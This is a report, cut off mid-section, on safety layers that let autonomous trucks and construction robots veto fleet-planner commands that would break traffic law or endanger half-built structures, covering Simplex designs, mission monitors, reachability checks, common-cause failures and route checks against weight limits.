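# Safety refusals in autonomous truck and construction-robot fleets: rejecting commands that break traffic law or threaten structural stability

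## Fleets, commands and the case for letting a machine refuse

An autonomous fleet is a group of machines that work without a human at the controls and take orders from shared software called the fleet planner, which assigns routes, loads, building work and times across all the machines. Each order it sends to a machine is a command. A few commands suit the fleet as a whole but would make one machine break traffic law, or load a half-finished structure in a way that could bring it down. Engineers can give each machine a safety layer, the part of its software that tests each command and can veto it, which stops the machine from carrying it out.

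Refusing unsafe commands has always been part of the job for human drivers and operators. If a dispatcher routes a truck over a bridge too weak for its load, the driver turns off before the bridge and phones the office. If a crane operator sees no column under one end of a beam, the operator keeps the beam on the hook. When the cab is empty, the machine itself or someone monitoring it remotely has to refuse.

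This report covers autonomous heavy trucks on public roads and robots on construction sites. As of the end of 2026, no deployed fleet appears to use one planner for both, so the evidence comes from separate work on each type of machine and from simulation.

### Driverless trucks

The figures for trucks come from the companies themselves, mostly through the trade press. Aurora Innovation, a US company that makes a driving system for heavy trucks, began hauling freight with nobody behind the wheel in May 2025. Its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported 100,000 driverless miles by that October. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the total had reached nearly 440,000 by the end of June 2026 and that the network had grown to ten routes across the southern United States. On some trips, a member of Aurora's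 roadside-assistance team rides in the rear seat. Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

The number of trucks doing this work is harder to establish. On 28 October 2026 Aurora told shareholders that it expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year. According to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*, the company then had "more than 20" built and about to join the fleet, and expected to reach a rate of 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate, plus the 20 already built, would give about 100 trucks, so the target also depends on the trucks already in service and on November's output, and Land Line gives no figure for either. In November, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported that supply delays and quality checks on components had slowed assembly. A German investors' article of 4 December, *Aurora Innovation Aktie*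 (2026), still counted only "more than 20" trucks built or in the fleet, and described a much-reported deal for 500 more as a non-binding letter of intent. The figure of 200 is best read as a target, and Aurora's figure of 30,000 trucks by 2030 is less certain still.

Kodiak AI, a smaller rival, had delivered 37 trucks by the end of September and logged more than 58,000 paid driverless hours, according to NewsBreak's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its main driverless customer, Atlas Energy Solutions, carries sand to oil wells in West Texas. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak and Atlas Energy Solutions Ink Autonomous Truck Deal* reports that Atlas ordered the trucks for private lease roads. Hours on such roads are weak evidence of how well a truck follows traffic law on highways.

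Kodiak was still preparing for driverless service on public highways. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) said it was on track to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. It planned to begin with five trucks carrying IKEA goods on a 219-mile stretch between Dallas and Houston. *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (Land Line, 2026) reported that Kodiak's earlier IKEA loads, more than 1,300 over four years, had travelled with a safety observer aboard. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) still described the highway debut as near. Kodiak aims to have 200 trucks running with nobody in the cab by the end of 2027.

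### Excavators, and robots that assemble

Construction started later. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company that adds sensors and computers to existing excavators, announced that its machines were digging without an operator on three active sites. One is a water treatment plant in Nevada, where Sundt Construction is the contractor. The other two are large earthmoving jobs, one in Texas for Champion Site Prep and one of 1.2 million cubic yards for Zachry Construction. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026), a trade-press account, attributes the claim to the company. Paid work began in mid-August, after supervised digging on active sites, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

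Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras* describes a site manager who sets the plan for the day and a human supervisor who watches the work and can intervene. The excavator then plans its own digging movements. Bedrock Robotics' website, *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World*, advertises a system that "doesn't just follow commands", but the phrase refers to working around problems and getting the job done. In the only refusal the company's August announcement describes, the excavator stops if a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, and waits until the area is clear. The announcement describes no test of the order itself, such as whether the planned dig would undermine a nearby footing.

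Most autonomous construction machines at work today move earth. Bedrock's next candidates are dump trucks, dozers and loaders, and it describes coordinated fleets of different machines as a future aim. Robots that assemble structures, by setting beams or laying blocks, are mainly in research or early use. Evidence about refusing a build step (any single placement, removal, fastening or excavation that changes a structure or the ground) therefore comes from laboratories and simulation much more than evidence about trucks does.

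### From the planner to the machine

A Swedish research project gives the clearest account of how an order reaches an automated truck. In *Automated Vehicle Traffic Control Tower 2*, Bin, Jiang and colleagues drew up a chain of command from interviews and workshops with partners including Volvo, Scania, Ericsson and the national transport administration. The chain is a design, so it shows how the industry expects the parts to fit together but not how well they perform.

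At the top of the chain, a logistics provider sets a mission to carry goods from one place to another within certain times. A fleet manager picks the trucks and proposes a route, using information about traffic and other fleets. The order then passes through the software of the company that supplies the automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human. Finally, the truck plans its own path along the road. Bin and colleagues place the duty to guarantee safety at this last stage. Reports of position and progress go back up the chain. This report refers to the logistics provider and the fleet manager together as the fleet planner.

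The design allows one fleet to include trucks with driving systems from different suppliers, so the safety layer on one truck may refuse a command that another truck accepts. Parties outside the chain can also change what is allowed. A road traffic manager sets rules, some of them by the hour, and can close off an area with a geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. The operator of a confined area such as a freight hub decides who may enter, how fast they may drive and where they park. A construction site with its own gate would also count as a confined area.

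Fleet planners are already in use. Einride, a Stockholm freight company, uses a platform called Saga AI to plan transport for more than 260 electric trucks and 10 autonomous ones, according to FleetOwner's *Einride eyes $250M in ’27 revenues, cash flow milestone the year after* (2026). These figures also come from the company, and they show that driverless trucks can be a small share of a planned fleet.

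Engineers divide driving itself into three levels, and SAE International, the body behind the standard levels of vehicle automation, uses the division in its scheme:

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Destinations and waypoints | Taking the road over the bridge |
| Tactical | Responding to events, deciding when to change lanes, turning, signalling | Moving left to pass a stopped car |
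| Operational | Steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the vehicle and the road | Braking to hold a safe gap |

Texas law follows the scheme, and Aurora and Kodiak do much of their driving in the state. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* defines the driving task as the tactical and operational functions and leaves out destinations and waypoints. This omission matters both for engineering and for deciding who is responsible for a bad route. Routing a truck over a forbidden bridge is a strategic choice, but the offence happens when the truck drives onto the bridge. An automated driving system that handled only the tactical and operational levels could steer, signal and brake without fault all the way across. "Command" therefore covers both routes and manoeuvres here, and a safety layer has to test both.

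### Two bad commands

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A contractor is putting up a concrete building. A casting yard some miles away makes the beams, driverless trucks carry them to the site, and robots lift them into place. One fleet planner directs the trucks and the robots.

The short road from the yard to the site crosses an old bridge with a weight limit. Most of the trucks may use it, but one heavy truck with a full load of beams is over the limit and has to take a longer road. The planner sends it by the short road.

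Meanwhile, a robot on the site is waiting to place a beam that needs a support under each end. The first support is standing, but the second, due that morning, is not there yet because the crew building it has fallen behind. The planner orders the robot to place the beam.

The two commands are wrong in different ways, though both look sensible in the planner's schedule, where the short road saves time and the support has a tick beside it. The first would break a legal limit even if the bridge were strong enough. The second would leave the free end of the beam unsupported, whatever permits had been issued.

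### Where bad commands come from

The simplest cause is old information. Bin and colleagues separate static information, which changes over weeks, months or years, from dynamic information such as weather and accidents, which needs much more frequent updates. They count the road network and ordinary traffic regulations as static. A weight limit would normally be static too, so a planner may rarely update it. If an inspector finds a crack and the road authority lowers the limit the same afternoon, the planner can keep routing trucks by the old limit for weeks. The missing support is the same problem on a shorter timescale, because the building record shows a support that is not yet in place.

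A planner can also lack facts about a particular machine. It may store a standard weight for each truck model but have no reading of what a given truck weighs after the yard loaded an extra beam. It may list a robot's rated lifting capacity but not the worn gripper that lowers it.

A planner's goal can also lead it to break the law. The planner scores possible plans, usually on some mixture of time and money, and picks the best. If nobody has entered the bridge limit, it treats the bridge as an ordinary shortcut. If programmers have entered the limit only as a penalty, a large enough saving elsewhere in the schedule outweighs it, and the planner picks the route that breaks the limit. Companies have a commercial reason to use such scores. Einride credits planning with most of the 5% to 10% advantage in cost of ownership that it claims for its trucks. A planner can treat the law as a hard limit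 and still pursue that saving, but only for laws that someone has entered.

The last cause is a fault or an attack. A command for a light truck might reach the heavy one, or an intruder might send a command that the planner never issued. Participants in the Swedish workshops regarded security as the biggest challenge in building such a system. They wanted checks that each task is valid and goes to the intended machine, but had no agreed framework for these checks. A veto on the truck would catch the misdirected route even if nobody found out why it was sent to the wrong truck.

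### What the machine can tell, and what it cannot

The main argument for a veto is that the machine is present where and when the command will take effect. A truck with load sensors can measure its own weight, and its cameras can read the sign in front of the bridge. A robot can check for the second support before it lets go of the beam. The argument is even stronger for digging because, as Move the Needle observes, each bucketful changes the ground that the excavator must interpret on its next pass. A plan made in the morning may therefore be wrong about the slope by noon.

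The planner's position can also give it information the machine lacks. The contractor may have a special permit for the heavy truck to cross the bridge, which the planner has on file but the truck does not. The second support may be standing after all, finished ten minutes ago by another robot but hidden from this one behind a stack of timber. A truck's sensors cannot detect an accident three miles ahead, which the road traffic manager may already have reported to the planner. Sensors also get dirty, drift and break. In each of these cases the planner has better information, and the machine would do well to obey.

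A safety layer can make two kinds of error. In a false veto, it refuses a lawful and safe command, as when the truck turns away from the bridge despite a valid permit. In a missed veto, it accepts a command it should have refused, as when the robot mistakes a stack of timber for the second support and lets go of the beam. With the same information and the same type of test, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A robot that releases a beam only when it is nearly certain that both supports are standing will drop fewer beams, but it will spend more time holding beams over sound supports.

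Better information can reduce both errors at once, but only if it is new. If the truck checks its route against a copy of the planner's outdated map, it will approve the same bad route, and the veto will add almost nothing. A reading from the truck's own load sensors, or a message that the permit exists, is more useful than checking the same map again.

The contractor should fix the planner, since one with current limits and true weights would issue fewer bad commands. Machines would still need to be able to refuse, because some facts change after a command goes out and a message can reach the wrong truck. False vetoes are a stronger objection. They delay work, and people who see a machine refuse good orders all week may start to override it by habit, even when it is right. Stopping can also be dangerous. A truck stopped on a highway shoulder is a hazard to other traffic, which is why US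 rules require a warning there and why driverless operators sought an exemption to give it with beacons on the cab. Even so, wrongly accepting a command is far worse than wrongly refusing one in the example. The beams arrive late if the truck wrongly refuses the bridge, but if the robot wrongly accepts the order to place one, the beam falls, possibly onto people.

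## How a machine tests a command before carrying it out

Many safety layers follow a design called Simplex, which began as a way to change a factory's control software without stopping the factory. It lets a plant try new software while older software is kept ready to take over. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a production process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install the improvement because the last code change had shut the process down. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) explains how the design works in control systems and demonstrates it on a coating process from semiconductor manufacturing.

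The Simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody has proved safe with a simpler one that engineers have good reason to trust. The capable controller stays in charge until the system gets close to danger, and then a switch hands control to the trusted one. Crenshaw (2008) described the result as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. Runtime assurance is the general name for methods that check a system while it runs and step in when necessary.

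The two controllers have to differ in design. Sha and colleagues noted that the standard practice was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority answer. This guards against a broken computer, but every copy has the same design errors, so they can all agree on a wrong answer. They proposed pairing programs that may give different outputs as long as both meet the same requirements. One of their examples was the oxygen mask on an airliner, which is much cruder than a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive.

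The switch also has to act early enough. Sha and colleagues divided a system's states into operational states, in which it works as intended, mishap states, which involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap. For a truck approaching a stopped car, the margin is measured in metres, and the switch can hand over control at any point that still leaves room to brake. A robot that releases a beam where a support is missing has almost no margin, because the beam is already falling when the error shows. The machine has to test a command like that before it starts to act.

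In a fleet, the planner is the capable controller, the safety layer is the switch, and the fallback, which can also be a person, is the trusted controller. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2025) described an onboard monitor that passes control to a remote operator when the vehicle cannot continue safely by itself. They evaluated it on a parcel delivery task in a laboratory and on a test track. All the other vehicle experiments below used simulated cars.

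### Refusing, correcting or sending back

A safety layer that finds a fault in a command can reject it and start the fallback. It can also change the command just enough to make it acceptable, or return it to the planner with the reason and request a better one.

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a guard that corrects commands. A neural network drives a simulated car by sending two numbers between −1 and 1. One stands for throttle when positive and brake when negative, and the other for steering. Five rules, covering obstacles, speed, red lights, pedestrians and sharp turns, each set a limit on one of the numbers. The guard then picks the permitted command closest to the original:

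$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in C} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $x_0$ is the network's command and $C$ is the set of commands that satisfy all the rules. Suppose the network outputs a throttle of 0.6 and the red-light rule limits throttle to at most −0.2. The guard changes the throttle to −0.2, which applies the brakes, and leaves the steering unchanged. If the network's command already satisfies every rule, it is the closest permitted command, so the guard doesn't change it.

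Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, using three random seeds. The guarded car completed 81.3% of them cleanly. The same network without the guard had scored 70.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. The car also drove more slowly, so it ran out of time on more routes, and the share of routes with a low-speed penalty rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. On familiar routes, where the network already drove well, the guard lowered the success rate by one percentage point.

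This method suits speed and steering, which can change a little at a time, better than it suits routes and build steps. A truck cannot partly avoid a weak bridge, and placing a beam halfway would be worse than leaving it on the hook. The simulated car met a similar limit when its network steered into the oncoming lane. No acceptable driving command remained, so the guard stopped the car. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that a guard of this kind can block an unsafe command but cannot produce a safe path that the planner never proposed.

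Sending a rejected command back gives the planner a chance to find a safe alternative. In an older design, the safety layer overrode a bad action at once. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer first sends the planner the constraint that the action breaks, for instance by giving the position of an obstacle the planner missed, and requests a new action. If the new action fails the same test, the safety layer carries out its own safe action, which in the paper's vehicle is controlled braking.

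Bansal and colleagues prove that this exchange cannot let an unsafe action through, because every action the vehicle carries out either has passed the test or is the trusted fallback. The proof assumes that the test never passes an unsafe action, that the vehicle starts in a state with a safe fallback, and that each fallback leads to another such state. It does not depend on how well the planner interprets the constraint or on the quality of its second answer.

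The extra attempt takes time, however. In a simulation where the planner could accept constraints, the vehicle finished 29 of 39 routes on which the planner had missed an obstacle. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the vehicle reached the zone where the safety layer brakes. A construction robot may have more time, because it can keep a beam on the hook while the planner searches for another task, provided that holding the beam is safe.

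The idea of a refusal with a reason is older than these systems. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions for a robot to accept an instruction from a person:

- It knows how to do the task.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- Its relationship to the person obliges it to obey.
- The task breaks no rule about what is permissible.

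They demonstrated the idea with a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected the drop and it refused because there was "no support ahead". The person then promised to catch it, and it accepted the next order to walk. The heavy truck could use a similar exception if the contractor really had a permit for the bridge. But the robot accepted the promise without checking that the person could catch it. On a building site, a safety layer can't reliably block unsafe commands if it accepts a planner's assurance that the second support is standing without checking it.

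### Testing a command against the whole job

A command can be wrong even when a vehicle can carry it out without a collision. For example, a monitor that checks only for collisions would let a heavy truck cross a weak bridge. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor for such commands, which was tested in simulation.

Tsai and Hariri describe a mission by the checkpoints the vehicle must pass, its goal, the regions it must not enter and its remaining fuel budget. For the heavy truck, the casting yard might be a checkpoint, the building site the goal and the weak bridge a restricted region. The monitor also needs limits for safe driving, and they use a minimum distance from any collision, time to collision and margin from the edge of the road.

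The monitor tests each command before the vehicle carries it out:

1. It starts from the vehicle's present state and its progress through the mission.
2. It predicts the vehicle's state one step later if the vehicle follows the command.
3. It updates the mission record, for instance by marking a checkpoint as passed.
4. It tests whether the predicted state is safe to drive in and whether the vehicle could still finish the mission.
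5. If either test fails, it rejects the command and starts the fallback, in which the vehicle follows its lane and slows down.
6. If both tests pass, it predicts the next step from the new state and tests again.
7. It accepts the command once $H$ predicted states in a row have passed.

The number $H$ is the prediction horizon. Written as a formula, the monitor accepts a command only if

$$(\hat{x}_{t+k}, \hat{z}_{t+k}) \in S_p \cap S_m \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, H.$$

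Here $\hat{x}$ is the vehicle's predicted state and $\hat{z}$ is its predicted progress. The set $S_p$ contains the states that are safe to drive in, and $S_m$ contains those from which the vehicle can still complete the mission. The command is vetoed if any of the $H$ predicted states is bad.

Tsai and Hariri added missions to highway-env, an open-source highway simulator, and deliberately corrupted the commands. Some faults made the vehicle skip a checkpoint or reach it late. Others sent it towards or into a restricted zone, or delayed it until it could no longer finish within its budget. They placed the faults where the effects would matter most, such as near a zone boundary. Some of the faults persisted and others partly cleared.

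They compared the new monitor with four others and with no monitor at all. Each setup faced the same traffic, layouts and faults in 108 runs, which came from three random seeds and three arrangements of checkpoints.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 30.33 |
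| Driving safety, looking ahead | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 2.76 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 49.63 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Driving safety and mission, looking ahead | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 5.43 |

The new monitor raised the success rate from 0.44 to 0.73. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.09 either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The three monitors that checked only driving safety detected no mission faults. This was almost certain to happen, since they had no information about checkpoints or zones, but it does show that safe driving alone did little to keep the vehicle on its mission.

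The monitor that applied the mission rules only to the present state detected faults at a rate of 0.41 and started the fallback about 30 times per run, but the vehicle completed no more missions than with no monitor. It often detected the problem when the vehicle could no longer finish the mission. Most of the benefit therefore came from testing the mission rules on predicted states.

Restricted-zone violations fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15, which still leaves a violation in roughly one run in seven. That rate would be far too high for a bridge that cannot carry the truck. However, Tsai and Hariri placed their faults to make the test difficult, so the rate can't be used to predict how often a real truck would make the mistake.

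The monitor does not depend on how the planner works. In a smaller trial, with 36 runs per setup, Tsai and Hariri used commands from a neural network that had learned to drive on a highway. The network completed 28% of its missions on its own, 25% with a safety layer that covered only driving, and 75% with the mission monitor.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 runs from their main experiment in which the vehicle failed even though their monitor had started the fallback. Of these, 24 were driving-safety failures and 6 were restricted-zone violations. Traffic was dense in 21 of the 30. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the main weakness is recovery, because slowing down in a lane cannot undo a missed turn. But detection was late or absent in 9 runs, so better recovery would probably not have prevented every failure.

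### How far ahead to look

The monitor's horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, determines how early it can veto a command. Suppose each step covers one stretch of road and the weak bridge is on the third stretch after the yard gate. A monitor that looks two steps ahead accepts the short road because it predicts only ordinary driving. By the time it predicts the bridge, the truck may be on a narrow road with nowhere to turn. A monitor that looks four steps ahead rejects the short road at the gate, where the truck can still take the longer one.

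Each additional step that a machine predicts adds some error. The prediction is also based on the vehicle following the same command throughout, but the planner may issue a new one after the first step. A machine that predicts far ahead can therefore reject a command because of a problem that the next command would have avoided.

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor at five horizons with injected faults. They then ran it without injected faults to measure false vetoes, which they define as the share of feasible commands it rejected.

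| Steps ahead (H) | Missions completed, with faults | Future faults detected | Fallbacks per run, with faults | False-veto rate, no faults | Missions completed, no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 16.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 15.36 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 5.19 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 5.52 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 5.46 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

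With a horizon of one or two steps, the monitor detected most faults but too late to save many missions, and it repeatedly triggered the fallback. At four steps, success rose to 0.72 and fallbacks dropped by about two-thirds. Longer horizons added almost nothing to success, so Tsai and Hariri prefer $H = 4$, which had the fewest fallbacks and requires the monitor to predict fewer states than six or eight steps would. Restricted-zone violations stayed at 0.15 at every horizon.

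The false-veto rates support that choice less well. The rate rose from 0.01 at one step to 0.11 at six, as the argument about long predictions would suggest, but then fell to 0.02 at eight. At $H = 8$, every run without faults also completed its mission. Taken at face value, the table makes eight steps look at least as good as four.

Those last two columns come from very few runs. Tsai and Hariri do not state the number, but each success rate is a multiple of one-sixth, as is the average number of fallbacks in the same runs, which would fit six runs for each horizon. If so, the difference between 0.83 and 1.00 is a single run. The experiment gives fair evidence that one or two steps are too few, but little evidence about how false vetoes change at longer horizons. A fleet operator would have to measure the false-veto rate again on its own routes, with many more fault-free runs.

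### Testing every future instead of one

Tsai and Hariri's monitor predicts a single future for each command. If another driver brakes unexpectedly, that prediction may be wrong. Reachability analysis deals with this by calculating sets of possible states.

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system that checks the driving decisions of a large language model by calculating which states the car could reach. The system gives the model a written description of the traffic and asks for a ranked list of actions, each combining a choice of speed, such as accelerating or stopping, with a choice of lane. Starting with the highest-ranked action, it calculates every state the car could reach while performing that action and removes those that would overlap with another vehicle's predicted position. If no states remain at some point in the period being checked, the action fails and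 the system tests the next one. If every action fails, the car follows a separate fail-safe plan.

In one case simulated by Lin and colleagues, a car was approaching a German junction with traffic lights at 7.7 metres per second, and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. This failed because the vehicle in front shrank the set of reachable states until it was empty at step 24 of 25, or 2.4 seconds ahead. The second choice, keeping the same speed in the right-hand lane, also failed. The third, slowing down in the present lane, passed. When the researchers added formal traffic rules to the test, slowing down failed too, and the car came to a standstill.

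The calculation uses a simplified model of the car that can do slightly more than the real one. An empty set therefore proves that the action has no safe path, but a non-empty set does not prove that the real car can follow one, so the path planner still has to find a path inside the set. Lin and colleagues prepare the fail-safe plan in parallel so that the car has another option if no safe action is available.

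The guarantee also depends on how SanDRA predicts the movements of other vehicles. Lin and colleagues tested this in closed-loop simulations, where the car's choices affected what happened next. They ran ten random seeds three times each at three levels of traffic. When SanDRA assumed that other drivers would take their most likely paths, and did not check traffic rules, the car avoided collisions in 73% to 83% of runs. When it allowed for every movement the other vehicles could make within assumed limits, the car avoided collisions in every run.

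Adding traffic rules to that stricter version raised the share of time steps the car spent on fail-safe actions from between 4% and 8% to about 26%. In the least demanding traffic, the average distance travelled fell from 113.6 to 85.6 metres. These changes are partly due to the test setup, because most runs began with the car closer to the vehicle in front than the rules allow, and it had to brake first.

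SanDRA also shows that a short prediction horizon can cause false vetoes. Lin and colleagues tried horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps on recorded urban traffic, and the longer ones did not reduce the share of scenes in which the system found a safe action. Under the shortest horizon, the car often could not complete a lane change before the prediction ended, so the test rejected the change as unfinished. An operator has to choose a horizon at least as long as the action being tested.

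The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o, the language model in the main tests, took 5.56 seconds to choose its actions. Neither method would determine whether a beam will stay up, because that requires testing the forces in the structure. A construction robot could still follow the same sequence, predicting the result of each build step and refusing if any predicted state is unsafe.

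### When one fault defeats both

A safety layer is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the planner's. Suppose that the planner gives a bad command once in 1,000 times and the safety layer misses one bad command in 100. If the two kinds of error are independent, a bad command gets through once in 100,000 times. Now suppose that one in ten of the planner's errors comes from a map that the safety layer also uses, so that the safety layer misses all of those. The rate becomes

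$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.000109,$$

or about 11 in 100,000. Better software in the safety layer would hardly help. Even if it caught every other error, 10 in 100,000 would still get through because of the map. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

In their experiment, Tsai and Hariri corrupted the planner's commands but not the sensors, and their monitor tested the commands against a mission whose zones and checkpoints came from the simulation. On a real truck, the monitor would miss an outdated bridge limit if the planner used the same one, a risk the experiment did not measure.

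Complete separation would solve the problem, but it would also cause false vetoes, because the planner often has information that the safety layer needs. Bansal and colleagues worked out which of the planner's outputs a safety layer can use without losing its guarantee. In their vehicle, the safety layer guards against one failure, the planner's neural network missing an obstacle. It has its own obstacle detector, which applies a simple geometric method to data from a laser scanner.

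The safety layer must not use anything that feeds the network's obstacle detector. Suppose a faulty preprocessing step makes the network miss a parked car. Let $a$ be the chance that this error affects the driving plan, and $b$ the chance that the fault spreads to the safety layer if that layer uses the same step. The chance of an unsafe plan is then $ab$, which is a quarter if both are one half. If the safety layer doesn't use that step, it catches the error and the chance is zero.

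The safety layer can use the planner's lane detection because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds the other. The safety layer's guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detector fails, but sharing lane detection adds some risk if both fail. In that case, let $a$ and $c$ be the chances that an obstacle error and a lane error, respectively, affect the plan directly, and let $d$ be the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of an unsafe plan is $c$ if the safety layer ignores the planner's lanes and $c + ad - cad$ if it uses them. If $a$, $c$ and $d$ are all one half, using the planner's lanes raises the risk from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 75% without a safety layer.

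In return, the vehicle makes fewer unnecessary stops. Bansal and colleagues placed an obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's own, and ran each arrangement ten times. The car finished only one run with the older safety layer, which had no lane information, and seven with the layer that used the planner's lane information. It did not hit the obstacle in any of these runs. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, both safety layers stopped the car every time, while the network without a safety layer crashed every time. The obstacles never moved and there was no other traffic, so the tests provide little evidence about performance on busy roads.

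Bansal and colleagues' definition of independence has a gap that matters for a fleet, because it treats two functions as independent when neither feeds the other, even if both rely on the same sensor. Lane detection and obstacle detection in their car use the same camera and laser data, so a dirty lens or a failing scanner could cause errors in both at once. The safety layer's own detector also needs the scanner. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all the sensors work. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard is more exposed to shared faults, because its information about the scene comes from the outputs of the network that it corrects. Radar helps when the camera does not recognise an object, but the guard can act only on hazards that appear in those outputs.

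Checks are independent only if their information comes from separate sources. Two programs written by different teams are not independent checks on a bridge's weight limit if both read it from the same database. The sign at the bridge and the truck's load sensors are separate sources. A construction robot placing a beam on two supports could use force as well as sight. If its camera mistakes a stack of timber for the second support, the building record and the safety layer may both show two supports. But if the gripper still carries weight when the beam should be resting on both, the robot has evidence independent of the camera and can keep holding the beam.

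A physical fault in the machine can make the planner and the safety layer fail together. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work when a physical failure changes how the system behaves. For example, a truck with damaged brakes needs more distance to stop than its planner and safety layer calculate. The planner may then order a speed that is too high, the safety layer may approve it, and the fallback may brake too late. To account for the damage, the safety layer would have to measure how the truck responds to its brakes and update both its test and its fallback.

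## Checking routes and manoeuvres against traffic law

Before a safety layer can test a command against traffic law, someone has to turn the law into conditions that a computer can check. This is easier for routes, because most rules about where a truck may go already contain numbers. Rules about manoeuvres are harder to convert because they cover several seconds of movement and often depend on what other drivers do.

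### Testing a route one segment at a time

Route-planning software stores a road network as segments, each running from one junction to the next. The safety layer can check each segment of a route in order, comparing its limits with the facts about the truck. Every segment has to pass, so a route of forty segments fails if just one has a bridge too weak for the truck.

| Condition | Facts about the road | Facts about the truck |
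|---|---|---|
| Total weight | Posted limit for the bridge or road | Weight with today's load |
| Axle loads | Limits for single axles and groups of axles | Load on each axle and the distances between axles |
| Height | Clearance under bridges and cables | Highest point of the truck or its load |
| Cargo | Bans on certain goods, for instance in tunnels | What is on board |
| Road class | Truck routes, streets closed to through traffic | Type of truck and place of delivery |
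| Hours | Times when trucks may not enter | Expected arrival at that segment |
| Closures | Roadworks, accidents, emergency zones | Present position |

Since the planner may have only standard figures for the last column, the weight has to come from a scale or the truck's load sensors. Height has to be measured separately, because if the yard crew stacks the beams on thicker timbers than usual, the top of the load rises while the weight hardly changes.

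Time-of-day limits apply when the truck reaches the road segment. A truck that leaves at 6.30 may be on schedule to reach a street before it closes to trucks at 7.00, then lose half an hour in traffic and arrive too late. The safety layer therefore has to repeat the check during the trip and whenever it receives notice of a closure or the load changes.

California's new rules set such conditions for driverless trucks. The state barred automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from public roads until 28 April 2026, when California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that manufacturers could apply for permits to test and deploy them. According to California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative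 hearing, driverless trucks may use only specified routes that are legal for their size, weight and loading. They may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and household movers may not use them. A truck carrying a concrete beam long enough to count as oversized would therefore need a human driver.

Local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less are also generally closed to these trucks. A truck may use such a road if the road allows its weight class and lies on a direct route between freight hubs, shippers' premises, fuel stations, terminals or other non-residential facilities. It may also use one on a designated detour or when a first responder directs it there. A map can include speed limits and weight classes, but detours and first responders' instructions only become known during the trip, and "direct" has no numerical definition. The briefing paper also does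 not specify whether the site of a half-built apartment block counts as a non-residential facility.

Temporary closures leave the least time to respond. Local emergency officials in California can now send manufacturers an electronic boundary around an incident, and the California DMV gives each manufacturer two minutes from the message to direct its vehicles out of the area. No other automated vehicle may enter until the incident ends. A safety layer that only downloads a new map every night would accept a route through a fire scene. The layer needs a direct feed of closures, and the manufacturer needs a way to pass them to each of its trucks on the road, regardless of whose planner routed it.

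### The bridge formula

A weight limit can depend on the shape of the truck. Two trucks of equal weight strain a bridge differently if one is shorter, because the shorter truck puts its load on a shorter length of the span. US federal law deals with this in section 127 of Title 23 of the United States Code, which covers the Interstate highways. It allows 20,000 pounds on a single axle, 34,000 on a tandem (two axles close together) and 80,000 in total. It also limits the weight on every group of two or more consecutive axles:

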